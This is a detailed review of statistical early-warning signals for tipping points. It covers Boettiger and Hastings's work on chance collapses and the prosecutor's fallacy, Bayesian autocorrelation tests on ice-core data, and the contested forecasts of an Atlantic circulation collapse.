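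The detection rate of 34 percent is probably too high for *Daphnia* populations in general, because Boettiger and Hastings picked chemostat H6 for its rising variance. Selecting on the signal rather than the outcome probably gave a larger estimate of m than a typical deteriorating population would, and a larger drift is easier to detect. With four parameters and 16 observations, the estimates behind the simulations are also very uncertain, but the simulations use them as if they were exact.

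H6 may not have been approaching a fold. Boettiger and Hastings cite the *Daphnia* experiment as an example of a transcritical bifurcation, in which two states exchange stability and neither vanishes. Recovery also slows before a transcritical bifurcation, but the system need not jump. Drake and Griffen's reference populations could have been used to check the false-positive rate directly, but Boettiger and Hastings analyse only H6.

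The perfect score for the glaciation needs the most caution. To match the earlier analysis, Boettiger and Hastings interpolated the ice-core data to equal time steps, although they warn in the same paper that interpolation adds artificial autocorrelation. An interpolated point lies on a straight line between its neighbours and so resembles both. If the original measurements are more widely spaced in one part of the record than in another, the added autocorrelation can create or hide a trend. Interpolation also adds observations without adding information, which can inflate the deviance. The likelihood method could have used the original, unevenly spaced measurements.

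According to the paper, the stable comparison records came straight from the fitted model, without interpolation, so the false-positive rate of 0 percent doesn't cover false alarms that interpolation might cause. The researchers also removed the slow trend from the ice-core data, although their drifting model predicts a slow shift in the mean.

A low false-positive rate in these simulations means only that the fitted stable model rarely produces such a record. Real systems can be stable in other ways. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) report in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that whole classes of systems always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. If neither model describes a system well, the likelihood test can still favor the drifting one because it is more flexible. The stable records in the comparison also had not been selected for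 ending in a chance collapse. Boettiger and Hastings applied the same pair of models to that case later that year.

### A version that does not assume a fold

Later researchers kept the idea of fitting a changing system directly but relaxed some of its assumptions. Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, assumed only that the autocorrelation φ between neighbouring observations changes in a straight line:

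φ(t) = a + bt,

where t runs from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end. Their method starts by treating every slope b between −1 and 1 as equally plausible and uses the data to calculate the probability that b is positive. They counted a probability of at least 0.95 as a warning signal. Like the likelihood test, the method needs no window, and they extended it to unevenly spaced data so that they would not have to interpolate.

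They tested it on 1,000 simulated records for each of 17 slopes. These are the numbers of records, out of 1,000, in which it found a signal:

| Rise in autocorrelation over the record | 500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 425 | 685 |
| 0.2 | 907 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 999 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is about 5 percent when autocorrelation is constant. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues report 54 false positives in 9,000 simulations of the shorter records, but most of those simulations had falling autocorrelation and almost never caused an alarm. As in the 2012 study, they simulated the records from the same model they then fitted.

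They applied the method to the cold periods before 17 Dansgaard–Oeschger events, the abrupt warmings in which Ditlevsen and Johnsen had found no significant signal. Five periods passed the 0.95 threshold, whether they removed no trend, a linear trend or a quadratic one. Their conclusion gives six for the quadratic trend, but their table shows five. Six periods passed when they removed a more flexible trend. They attribute the difference from Ditlevsen and Johnsen's result to using more finely sampled data and no windows.

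If the 5 percent false-positive rate applied to the ice core, 17 stable periods would produce five or more signals only about once in a thousand tries, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, all 17 records end at an abrupt warming. If any of those warmings were chance transitions, selecting records by their outcome could have produced some of the signals.

Different methods also detect warning signals before different events. Niklas Boers had earlier found significant signals before events 4 and 15, using particular frequency bands in the ice-core record. For those two events, Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues put the probability of rising autocorrelation at about 10 percent or less. Their average across all 17 events was about 63 to 65 percent. They concluded that some events may have involved a loss of stability, but others could have been pure chance. They also noted that their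 model cannot predict when a system will tip, because it assumes that autocorrelation changes linearly, which is unrealistic near a bifurcation.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did try to predict a date. They used the same combination of a fold and a linear drift as Boettiger and Hastings, but without the linear approximation near the fold:

dX = −(A(X − k)² + λ) dt + σ dB.

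Here X is an indirect measure of the strength of the Atlantic circulation, and k is its value at the fold. λ stays constant until 1924 and then rises linearly to zero at the tipping time, when the stable state vanishes. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the study used sea surface temperatures since 1870 from the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland. To remove the effect of global warming, it subtracted twice the global average.

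Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's maximum likelihood estimate of the tipping time is 2065, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. They obtained the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and re-estimating the tipping time for each. Boettiger and Hastings had also simulated a stable model, but every system simulated in the Atlantic calculation was heading for a fold. The interval therefore measures uncertainty about when the circulation will tip, not about whether it will. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen addressed whether it will tip separately, by first checking that variance and autocorrelation had risen significantly above their earlier levels. They stated that their results depend on the model being approximately correct.

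The estimated dates have changed with the calculation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's April 2023 preprint gave 2069, with an interval of 2034 to 2128. The first published version gave an interval of 2025 to 2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a coding error that shifted the estimate by eight years. Subtracting the global average temperature once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice gives 2123.

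*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used reconstructions that combine observations with ocean models and gave an average estimate of 2050. It cautioned that the agreement with the earlier estimate might be coincidental and that the quality of its data was questionable.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, objected that many other models could produce similar data. They applied the dating method to simulations of a linear system with no bifurcation, in which the average shifted and the random disturbances became more strongly correlated over time. The method still predicted a collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's goodness-of-fit check didn't reveal the problem, because their model, though wrong for these simulations, fitted them about equally well.

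The estimated date also depends on the temperature data. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the gaps with values close to the average. This makes early temperatures look less variable than they were, so the variance rises later partly because there are more measurements. Ben-Yami and colleagues tried other datasets and other ways of inferring the circulation from temperature, and obtained some dates in the year 4700 or later, and in some cases no finite date.

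Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had argued for a fold by pointing to climate models in which the circulation weakens along the curve their equation predicts. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that these simulations are old, that almost any such curve could be made to fit them, and that a more recent simulation does not seem to follow it. The fold equation is also guaranteed to be accurate only very close to the bifurcation, and the historical record may be far from it.

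### A model that can decline without tipping

The most direct test of the Atlantic date came in Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential* AMOC collapse (AMOC is the usual abbreviation for the Atlantic circulation). They replaced the squared term with a cubic, an approach that they took from *Evaluating model uncertainty in critical threshold estimations from time series data* (2026):

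dX = −(A(X − k)³ + C(X − k) + λ) dt + σ dB.

In this model, the strength of the pull back to the stable state is 3A(X − k)² + C. If A is positive and C is negative, the pull can weaken to zero and the system can tip. If both are positive, the pull never falls below C, and the circulation can only decline smoothly. Whether there is a tipping point therefore depends on the values of A and C estimated from the data, whereas the squared equation has one built in.

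The cubic model, fitted to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's temperature series, gave A = 0.29 and C = 1.68, so it has no tipping point. It can still produce warning signals, because the pull back toward equilibrium, which was about 3.06 per year before 1924 in their fit, could weaken to 1.68 before strengthening again. The cubic model fitted the data at least as well as the fold model, and AIC favoured it by 10 points.

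An AIC score alone would leave the error rates unknown, by Boettiger and Hastings's argument. But Morr and colleagues also simulated 1,000 records from the cubic model, none of which was heading for a collapse. About 75 percent showed a significant warning signal on Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's test, the same share as for records from the fold model. The dating method then typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century. This is strong evidence against the date, because the method would probably have produced a similar one even if no collapse were coming.

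Morr and colleagues also found that the confidence interval was too narrow. When they simulated a fold in the year 3924 with a small value of A, the original procedure's 95 percent intervals almost never contained the true date. An improved version of the code produced intervals that contained it 45 percent of the time. The procedure performed much better at the values Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated, which are far from those in this example. A less extreme example is more worrying, because about 15 percent of the intervals ended by 2109 when the true tipping date was 2174.

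Part of the reason is a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added to stabilise the calculation. It discourages small values of A, which tend to go with late tipping dates. Without the penalty, the interval runs from 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with the improved code. A Bayesian version that discourages small A less strongly gives 2055 to 2512. All these ranges still assume that the circulation is approaching a fold.

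None of this shows that the circulation is safe, and Morr and colleagues do not dispute that it may have become less stable or could collapse. Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that detecting a loss of stability is easier than dating a collapse, because it doesn't require forecasting future conditions or an exact model of the ocean. In an earlier analysis, several of them found that slowing down in Atlantic temperatures remained significant after they allowed for errors in the data.

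Morr and colleagues, however, found two mistakes in how Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's own temperature series was constructed, one in averaging over areas of different size and the other in including places covered by sea ice. Once they corrected these mistakes, the rises in variance and autocorrelation were no longer significant, but the estimated tipping date hardly changed.

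## October 2012: simulated populations that collapse by chance

None of the artificial stable records in the 2008 climate study or the May 2012 likelihood test ended in a collapse, while all the historical records did. Most of the artificial records came from linear models, which have only one stable state and so cannot collapse into another. In October 2012, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, by Boettiger and Hastings, added the missing comparison, a set of stable systems that collapsed by chance.

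The idea went back two years, to *Wrong picture, wrong model* (Boettiger 2010), an entry in the online notebook. Boettiger noted there that a system drifting towards a fold usually shows a visible decline in its average before it jumps. Researchers more often described a flat average followed by a sudden jump, which a system with two stable states will produce by chance if one waits long enough. A flat average doesn't prove that the jump happened by chance, however, because Boettiger could also construct a driven transition with a flat average. Some months later Boettiger remarked to Hastings, then Boettiger's doctoral mentor, that historical collections such as the climate records of Dakos and colleagues might be selecting for chance transitions. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, recalls that Hastings asked for a demonstration and later suggested the title.

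### A population with a threshold

The demonstration needed a population that could collapse while its conditions stayed the same. Boettiger and Hastings used a model that follows individual births and deaths. In a population of n animals, these happen at the rates

births: b(n) = eKn² / (n² + h²)

deaths: d(n) = en + a.

Boettiger's notebook sets e to 0.5, K to 1,000, h to 200 and a to 180. (In the paper, the numerator of the birth rate is Kn² with K = 500, which is equivalent.) Each animal has a death rate of 0.5, and the population loses another 180 animals per unit of time whatever its size, as it might under a fixed harvest. Births level off at 500 per unit of time in a large population. In a small one, they are roughly proportional to n², as they would be if animals had trouble finding mates.

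Births and deaths happen at random, one at a time. A population reaches size n only through a birth at size n − 1 or a death at size n + 1, and leaves size n at the next birth or death.

On average the population is steady where births equal deaths. Setting b(n) = d(n) and multiplying out gives

n³ − 640n² + 40,000n + 14,400,000 = 0,

which has two positive solutions, at about 250 and 504. The rates on either side show which of the two is stable:

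| Population size | Births per unit of time | Deaths per unit of time | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 250 | 280 | −30 |
| 250 | 305 | 305 | 0 |
| 380 | 392 | 370 | +22 |
| 504 | 432 | 432 | 0 |
| 600 | 450 | 480 | −30 |

A population of 380 or 600 tends to return to 504, the valley floor. A population of 200 tends to die out. The ridge top at 250 is an Allee threshold, the size below which a population dies out.

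The parameters stay constant during a run, so there is no loss of stability for an early-warning signal to detect. At the stable population size of 504, the slopes of the birth and death rates give a pull of α = 0.27, which corresponds to a recovery time of just under four time units. Random births and deaths make the population vary around this size with a standard deviation of about 40. The threshold is more than six standard deviations away, so a chance collapse is rare. A standard approximation for birth–death models gives an average wait of roughly 320,000 time units.

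### A first run that showed nothing

The effect did not appear at the first attempt, which Boettiger described in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, a notebook entry from February 2012. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 129 collapsed. Kendall's tau for the variance ranged from −1 to 1 both in the populations that collapsed and in those that survived, and the two groups looked the same. Variance rose before some of the collapses, so there were false positives, but choosing populations that had collapsed did not make them more common, and Boettiger remarked that this was not much of a fallacy.

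The entry also suggested a reason. The run of bad luck that caused each collapse was shorter than the time between recordings of the population. Observations in this simulation appear to have been 50 time units apart, or more than 13 recovery times. Only about two millionths of any displacement remains after that long, so successive observations were practically independent. A population that has left its usual range takes only about ten time units to fall to the threshold, so most of the 129 falls would have begun and ended between two observations.

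In *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger then recorded the population 50,000 times over 5,000 time units, or once every 0.1 time units. This time the taus before a collapse did lean upwards, most clearly for the variance. But this version was also flawed. It kept each record running until the population reached zero, so the last observations included the fall below the threshold, when the population really was being pulled towards extinction. Boettiger's later code leaves out every observation at or below 250.

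Changing the sampling after a null result matters less here than it would in a study measuring how often something happens in nature, because Boettiger and Hastings wanted to show that the bias can occur, and there was a physical reason to expect it only when observations are frequent. The first run also suggests that a historical record with long gaps between observations may be free of this bias, because it misses the fall. The computing cluster limited how finely they could sample. In May 2012 Boettiger (2012) noted that finer sampling or more runs crashed it, and judged the existing sample good enough.

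### The published simulation

The paper's main result is based on 266 collapses. The preprint gives the number of simulated populations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. Only 20,000 is consistent with its statement that about 1 percent of the simulations collapsed, since 266 is 1.3 percent of 20,000 but 27 percent of 1,000. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, also used 20,000 and described their method as exactly the same as in the earlier paper.

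The preprint's description of the sampling, with runs of 50,000 time units and an observation every 50, is harder to accept. It seems to match the first run, in which 12.9 percent of the populations collapsed. At that rate, about 2,600 of the 20,000 populations would have collapsed. Only about a tenth as many did, which is what we would expect if the runs were a tenth as long. *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (Boettiger 2013) gives code with 20 batches of 1,000 populations, each recorded 50,000 times over 5,000 time units. The published result almost certainly came from runs like these. The discrepancy matters because anyone who repeated the study with an observation every 50 time units would probably find no effect.

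The analysis in that code goes as follows:

1. Keep the populations that are at or below 250 when the run ends.
2. Find the first moment at which each one fell below 250, and take the 200 observations before it, which cover 20 time units.
3. Compute the variance and the autocorrelation in a moving window half as long as this record, and summarise each trend with Kendall's tau.
4. Repeat the calculation on runs chosen without regard to how they ended.

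The collapsed populations had taus skewed towards positive values for both variance and autocorrelation, compared with the unselected runs. A researcher who saw only the collapsed populations would have seen the two standard warning signals rise before many of the collapses, even though conditions had never changed.

The two sets of records in the 2013 code are not closely matched. The unselected records have 501 observations, against about 200 for the collapses, and tau varies more between short records. That could account for some of the very high taus before a collapse, but it would produce very low ones just as often, so it can't explain a skew in one direction. The unselected records also start with every population at exactly 500, so their variance starts at zero and grows. If anything, this should raise their taus and make the difference between the two sets look smaller.

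Boettiger and Hastings repeated the exercise with a model of grazing by the ecologist Robert May. In its usual form, the amount of vegetation V changes at the rate

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − cV² / (V₀² + V²).

The first term is growth that slows as the vegetation approaches a limit K. The second is the amount eaten, which levels off at c once there is more vegetation than the herd can consume. For some values of c, the pasture has two stable states, lush and overgrazed, and random disturbances can move it from lush to overgrazed. The taus before these chance transitions were also skewed towards positive values, so the bias is not specific to one set of birth and death rates.

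### How one fast fall becomes a trend

Suppose the population has fallen by chance to 380. Births now exceed deaths by about 22 per unit of time, so staying at 380 takes continued bad luck, and falling further takes more. A population that lingers there usually recovers. Most of those that reach 250 fall quickly, in a run of mostly downward steps. According to large-deviation theory, which deals with such rare events, a chance fall typically takes about as long as a recovery over the same distance.

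Over a long stable stretch, the variance of this population is about 1,600. If the population instead falls steadily from 504 to 250 during one window, the variance in that window is 254²/12, or about 5,400. The autocorrelation also rises, because most values in a steady fall are far from the window's average and very close to their neighbours. In ordinary fluctuations, the population keeps crossing its average, so a value well above it may soon be followed by one well below.

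The moving window then spreads this one event over the whole analysis. Each window covers ten of the record's 20 time units, and the first ends about when the fall begins. Every later window contains a little more of the fall than the one before, so the variance rises almost without interruption and tau is close to 1. A reader couldn't tell from the smooth curve that a single excursion near the end produced it.

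The effect would be smaller in a longer record. If the record covered 200 time units instead of 20, and each window still covered half of it, only the last tenth of the windows would include any of the fall. Even if variance rose steadily across those windows and was higher than in every earlier window, this would add only about 0.19 to the average tau. The simulation was close to a worst case, with frequent observations and a record about twice as long as the fall. Boettiger and Hastings's result does not justify assuming an equally large bias in a record that covers hundreds of recovery times.

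### Whether a signal before a real collapse is a success

These populations died out after their variance rose, so whether the rise was a false positive depends on what researchers take it to show. Dakos and colleagues and the 2009 *Nature* review presented rising signals as evidence that a system had been losing stability as it approached a bifurcation. That conclusion would be wrong for the simulated populations, because the pull towards 504 was as strong when the fall began as at the start of the run.

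The mistake would also affect the reported detection rate. In a collection of ten driven collapses and ten chance collapses, a signal might precede five of the driven ones and eight of the chance ones. A researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart would report that the signal detected 13 of 20 approaching transitions, or 65 percent, although the true rate for driven transitions is 50 percent. Someone who then used the signal to monitor a slowly deteriorating lake would expect it to be more sensitive than it is.

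Even a manager who only wants a warning before the population dies out would gain little from this alarm. In the simulation, it starts only with the fall itself, less than three recovery times before the population reaches the threshold. By then a simple count shows far fewer animals than usual. Easing the harvest might still save them, but the count alone would be reason enough to do that. In 2013, other researchers took up the separate question of whether the pattern could help forecast chance collapses.

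### Where to end the record

If the fall causes the bias, the obvious remedy is to end each record before the fall begins. Dakos and colleagues had tried something similar, choosing by eye where to cut their climate records and erring on the early side. In the simulation, ending each record at 250 is too late, because the population has already fallen all the way from its stable size. Discarding another 10 or 15 time units would remove most of the bias.

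That is easy only because the simulation's stable size, threshold and recovery time are all known. With a historical record, the researcher has to estimate the stable state from the same data that may include the escape. Boettiger recalls that the paper's reviewers raised a related question about whether the stable state could be located accurately in such a case.

Deciding where to cut the record is harder still if the transition might have been driven, because the stable state then moves. In this model, raising the constant loss a from 180 to about 202 brings the population to a fold, and on the way its stable size drops from 504 to about 360. A population of 400 could be following its stable state downwards, or it could have started to fall by chance. A rule that cuts the record as soon as the population leaves its usual range would treat both cases the same way. In the driven case it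 would discard real evidence, including the best of it, since most of the rise in variance before a fold comes late.

How much this weakens the test depends on how slowly conditions change. Dropping the last ten recovery times hardly matters if a lake takes a thousand to reach its fold, but may remove most of the signal if it takes thirty. Researchers with a long record can compare several cut-offs. A trend that disappears when they drop the last few recovery times could easily have come from a chance fall, whereas a slow loss of stability should still leave a weaker trend. With a short or coarse record, there may be no cut-off that excludes the fall and keeps the signal.

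### How many real collapses happen by chance

In the simulation, only about one population in 75 collapsed by chance, over a period of more than 1,300 recovery times. Chance can still account for a large share of all collapses if few populations are deteriorating. Suppose that ten of 1,000 such populations are deteriorating and will certainly collapse. About 13 of the other 990 will collapse by chance, so a historian who collects all the collapses will have about 23 records, more than half of them chance transitions. If 100 of the 1,000 are deteriorating, chance accounts for only about 12 of 112 collapses. The historian cannot tell from the collapses alone which of these situations they came from.

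The simulated population was also unusually fragile, because its constant loss of 180 was 89 percent of the level at which the stable state disappears. Lowering the loss to 160 would make the average wait for a chance collapse about 20 million times longer, by the same approximation that gives 320,000 time units for the original model. Boettiger and Hastings had to place their population near the fold to get enough collapses to study. Chance collapse would be a practical concern for a real population only if it were also near a fold or faced much stronger noise. Such a population does deserve a warning, but rising variance is the wrong sign to look for, because the population's stability is low and constant.

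Strong noise makes the problem worse because it causes more chance collapses and hides the signal before driven ones. In a notebook post announcing the paper, Boettiger pointed to a 2012 finding by Perretti and Munch that indicators fail at noise levels common in ecological systems. Chance transitions could therefore make up a larger share of the apparent successes than of the collapses in a collection of noisy records.

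There is little direct evidence about real collapses. Ditlevsen and Johnsen classified the abrupt warmings in the Greenland record as chance transitions, but later analyses reached different conclusions. Boettiger and colleagues concede in their 2013 review that shifts caused by internal random events may be hard to distinguish from bifurcations.

Financial markets offer a partial parallel to Boettiger and Hastings's simulations. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* concluded that market crashes had a stochastic origin, yet found that variability had risen strongly before every known crash. If the study had included only crashes, the signal would have had a perfect record. But the researchers also examined lesser-known periods of rising prices and found seven strong increases in variability with no crash afterwards. The parallel is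 partial because a market whose random shocks are getting larger is not under constant conditions, as the simulated populations were. Still, the study shows that a signal can precede every collapse in a real collection without any critical slowing down.

The October paper therefore leaves open how often chance transitions occur. It argues that a researcher who cites a historical collapse as support for the theory of slowing down needs some reason, apart from the rising signal, to believe that the collapse was driven rather than a chance event.

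### The drifting model on the same collapses

Boettiger and Hastings also applied their likelihood method from May to the chance collapses. None of the fitted values of m, the rate of drift towards a fold, differed from zero, so this model-based test did not give the false warnings that tau gave. The two February notebook entries had recorded the same result with both coarse and fine sampling.

A likely reason is that the model fits one steady drift to the entire record. A value of m large enough to account for the fall at the end would also predict a gradual change in the earlier observations, and there was none. Kendall's tau measures only whether later windows have higher values than earlier ones, so a sudden event at the end counts as much as a slow change throughout.

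The authors warned that this does not make the model-based test immune. They had tried it on particular models and records, and a chance excursion that happened to build up gradually could look much more like drift. Their abstract calls the approach only "less subject to this bias". A test can also avoid false alarms by being insensitive, and a method that always estimated m as zero would have avoided them too. Establishing whether the test distinguishes chance from drift or had too little data to detect either would require its detection rate on driven populations observed equally often for an equally short time. Low sensitivity is possible, because the likelihood test had missed many drifting systems on the short records in May.

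### The case for replicated experiments

The authors mainly recommended experiments with replicates, which they said "avoid this pitfall entirely", rather than better statistics. The experimenter chooses the sample in advance, as in the *Daphnia* and Peter Lake experiments, so chance collapses appear in the data only as often as they naturally occur.

Replicates can show whether populations collapse at a consistent level of stress, which a single treated system with a control can't. If ten populations under the same slow deterioration all collapse at about the same level of stress, chance is a poor explanation, because chance collapses would be scattered over time and would also occur in the untreated populations. The experimenter can therefore identify the cause of a collapse without using the warning signal as evidence. This avoids the circular reasoning in which researchers use a rising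 signal to conclude that a past transition was driven, then use that transition as evidence that the signal works.

Two laboratory experiments published in 2012 came close to this ideal. Dai and colleagues grew yeast populations with an Allee effect, which also gives the simulated population its threshold, and showed that it created a fold. Variance and autocorrelation rose near the fold. Veraart and colleagues studied cyanobacteria, which intense light can harm. Models suggested that this harm also produces a fold, and as the populations approached it, they recovered from disturbances more slowly and their autocorrelation rose. Boettiger and colleagues count these experiments among the best demonstrations that folds occur in living systems and that the signals can be detected reliably before them, at least given enough data, replicates and controls. The experiments support the theory without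 relying on the way of collecting evidence that Boettiger and Hastings objected to.

Experiments can also vary the cause of a collapse. Cerini (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, used an automated system to follow populations of the single-celled organism *Paramecium caudatum* as they were driven to extinction. When a pollutant was introduced gradually, the animals first moved more slowly, then became smaller, then warning signals appeared, and finally numbers fell. This sequence did not occur when the stress came from introduced predators. A historical collection that mixed the two kinds of collapse would give an average that describes neither. The amount of warning in the pollutant experiment also depended on the statistical method, so analysts still have to make some choices even when experiments are replicated.

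"Entirely" is justified only if the experimenters analyse every replicate. Picking out one replicate for its rising variance, as Boettiger and Hastings had done in May, reintroduces selection. Laboratory results also may not carry over to natural systems. Experiments on yeast can show that slowing down precedes a fold, but not how many of the world's lakes are near one, or how often false alarms occur in lakes that are not. Nobody can run a replicated experiment on an ice age, so Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend comparing replicate systems "where possible" and otherwise treating a warning signal as a hypothesis to investigate.

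## 2013: whether chance collapses can be forecast

Boettiger and Hastings treated the rise in the signals before a chance collapse as a source of error. John Drake, who had run the *Daphnia* experiment with Griffen, replied in the same journal with *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013), which argued that this rise might help to forecast chance collapses. Three years earlier, Ditlevsen and Johnsen had concluded that such events could hardly be predicted.

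### The case for a forecast

The argument starts from the 2012 simulation, in which populations that later collapsed by chance tended to have higher taus than populations that Boettiger and Hastings had not selected. If a statistic tends to be higher in one group than in another, its value in a new case is some evidence about which group the case belongs to. For this purpose it doesn't matter that the population's stability never changed, because the manager of a fish stock wants to know whether it is about to collapse, whatever the cause.

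The manager still has to decide how high tau must be before acting. Drake's answer was decision theory, which, as Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, summarise it, would balance the strength of the evidence against the costs and benefits of raising an alarm. In the simplest version, the manager acts when

(probability of collapse) × (loss that acting would prevent) > (cost of acting).

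Suppose closing a fishery for a season costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if a collapse were coming. Closing it is then worthwhile whenever the probability of collapse is above 1 percent, even though up to 99 of every 100 closures would be unnecessary. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a signal.

The 2012 comparison started from each collapse and looked backwards, but a manager sees a population that has started to fall and has to judge whether it will keep falling or recover. The useful comparison is therefore between falls that continued and falls that stopped.

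### The same trend without a collapse

Boettiger and Hastings called Drake's interpretation "too generous". They argued in their reply that any large excursion produces the rising signals, whether or not a collapse follows. A March 2013 entry in the online notebook, *Collected notes from past few days* (Boettiger 2013), described an exchange with "John", evidently Drake, that had suggested two ways to test this. One was to use the original population model but select runs that reached a certain distance from the stable state. The other was to use a model with only one stable state, so that no collapse into another state was possible.

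For the second test, Boettiger and Hastings chose the linear model from the theory of slowing down, with a pull of α = 5 and a noise strength of σ = 3.5. Its recovery time is 0.2 time units, and X varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.1. They ran the model for 10 time units and kept the runs in which X fell to −4 or below, about 3.6 standard deviations from the stable state. Nothing in the model changes at −4, and X drifts back towards zero afterwards. They then took the 1,500 observations before each run reached −4, which cover just under four recovery times, and computed tau for the variance and autocorrelation as they had in 2012.

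The tau values tended to be positive in both models. A researcher who saw only the selected runs of the linear model would have found the usual warning signals, even though no transition could occur in that model.

The reply's text gives 20,000 runs for each model, but its figure caption gives 2,000 for the linear one. With these parameters, roughly 8 or 9 percent of runs should reach −4, or between 150 and 200 runs out of 2,000 and well over 1,500 out of 20,000. The text also mentions a sample of "a few hundred" large excursions, so the caption's figure is more plausible. Even the smaller sample is large enough to show a clear skew.

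The linear model is the stronger of the two tests. In the population model, the cutoff for a large excursion was the extinction threshold, 250 animals. About half the populations that reach it recover, but Boettiger's draft code left out nearly all of those, so this part of the reply nearly repeated the 2012 simulation. A cutoff of 300 would have included many populations that fell a long way and recovered.

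The linear model shows that rising signals are not specific to systems that can tip, but it leaves open whether they are useful in a system known to have a threshold. If a fish stock will die out below 250, a large enough excursion is the collapse, so anything that makes the excursion more likely is relevant to a forecast. Boettiger and Hastings wrote that the pattern appears whether or not a system is "at elevated risk for a transition". That is true of the system's long-run risk, which depends on its stability and its noise. But the risk over the next few weeks also depends on the current population, and is higher if the population has already fallen halfway to the threshold.

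### Long waits and short falls

How much a forecaster could gain depends on how long an excursion takes, which Boettiger and Hastings estimated using large-deviation theory. The average wait for a deviation of size L grows roughly as exp(L²/σ²), whereas the duration of the excursion itself grows only as log(L/σ). They leave out the strength of the pull, α. Including it makes the exponent in the first formula αL²/σ².

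The wait is long because X rarely gets as far out as L. In the linear model, the probability of finding X near L is proportional to exp(−αL²/σ²), so it falls rapidly as L increases.

The excursion is short because the linear model's ordinary fluctuations are statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. A climb from zero to L is therefore statistically equivalent to a return from L to zero in reverse. Returns are fast because the displacement shrinks in proportion to exp(−αt), so their duration grows with the logarithm of the distance. Climbs that reach L are usually just as fast. Slow climbs are possible, but they need an unlikely run of random shocks to last much longer.

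For Boettiger and Hastings's linear model, the exact formulas give these averages, in recovery times:

| Size of the deviation, L | Wait for it to happen | Time the final excursion takes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 525 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 15,900 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the length of the final excursion, from when X last leaves zero until it reaches L. Raising L from 3 to 5 makes the wait about 370 times longer but less than doubles the length of the excursion.

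Although the system is pulled away from collapse throughout a trajectory like this, it appears to be pulled towards it. Boettiger and Hastings note that this appearance has misled people before. They cite Russell Lande's 1985 argument that long periods of stability followed by rapid evolutionary change could arise entirely from small random steps. For populations, they cite an earlier experiment by Drake and Griffen, in which local extinctions followed the same pattern.

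Any warning of a chance collapse has to come during this short excursion. Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge that an event that is fast for the system may still be slow for its managers. An excursion of 1.7 recovery times would last about nine days for plankton that recover from a disturbance in five days, but 34 years for a forest that takes 20 years to recover, which might give managers time to intervene.

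### The odds halfway to the threshold

Suppose that X in the linear model has reached −2, halfway to −4. The chance that it will go on to −4 before returning to zero can be calculated exactly. Let x be the distance from zero, ignoring the sign, and p(x) the probability of reaching L first. After a very short time X will have moved a little, but the average of p over its possible new positions must still equal p(x). This requires

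(σ²/2) p″(x) − αx p′(x) = 0,

so p′(x) is proportional to exp(αx²/σ²). Since p is 0 at zero and 1 at L,

p(x) = S(x)/S(L), where S(x) is the integral of exp(αu²/σ²) from u = 0 to u = x.

With α = 5 and σ = 3.5, S(2) is 3.92 and S(4) is 232.8, so the probability is 3.92/232.8, or about 1.7 percent. X is halfway there in distance, but the pull gets stronger the farther out X goes, so the second half is much harder than the first.

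This supports Drake to some extent. After reaching −2, X takes 1.3 recovery times on average to get back to zero. In a randomly chosen period of that length, the chance of reaching −4 is only about 0.26 percent, so the displacement to −2 makes reaching −4 six or seven times more likely. An alarm at −2 would never miss an excursion to −4, since X has to pass −2 on the way, but it would give about 58 false alarms for each correct one.

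Moving the alarm closer to −4 makes it more reliable but leaves less time:

| Alarm when X reaches | Chance of reaching −4 before zero | False alarms per correct one | Average time left before a real event, in recovery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.6 |
| −2 | 1.7% | 58 | 1.2 |
| −3 | 8.5% | 11 | 0.5 |
| −3.5 | 26% | 3 | 0.2 |

The chance is even smaller for the population simulated in 2012, whose threshold is farther away relative to its usual fluctuations. The equivalent calculation for births and deaths gives a population that has fallen from 504 to 380, about halfway to the threshold, roughly one chance in 700 of reaching 250 before it recovers. At 300 animals the chance is about 13 percent, but by then the population is about 40 percent below its usual size.

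These alarms use only the present value of X, and no other statistic could improve on them in this model, because once α, σ and the present value are known, the past path of X gives no further information about its future. A rising variance or autocorrelation can help only because it roughly indicates that X is far from zero, which the manager can see directly. The same holds for the simulated population, where the number of animals alone determines the birth and death rates. Tau might add something in a real population with features that a count misses and that both models in this exchange lack, such as an ageing stock or a run of bad weather that tends to continue.

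### Where the two sides agreed

Boettiger and Hastings "heartily agree" with Drake that decision theory is needed, and the calculation shows why. If acting costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, acting on an alarm at −2 has an expected saving of 1.7. If it would prevent a loss of only 20, the probability of collapse has to exceed 5 percent, and the manager should wait until X is at about −2.7. By then well under one recovery time remains, and an action that takes longer than that to work would come too late.

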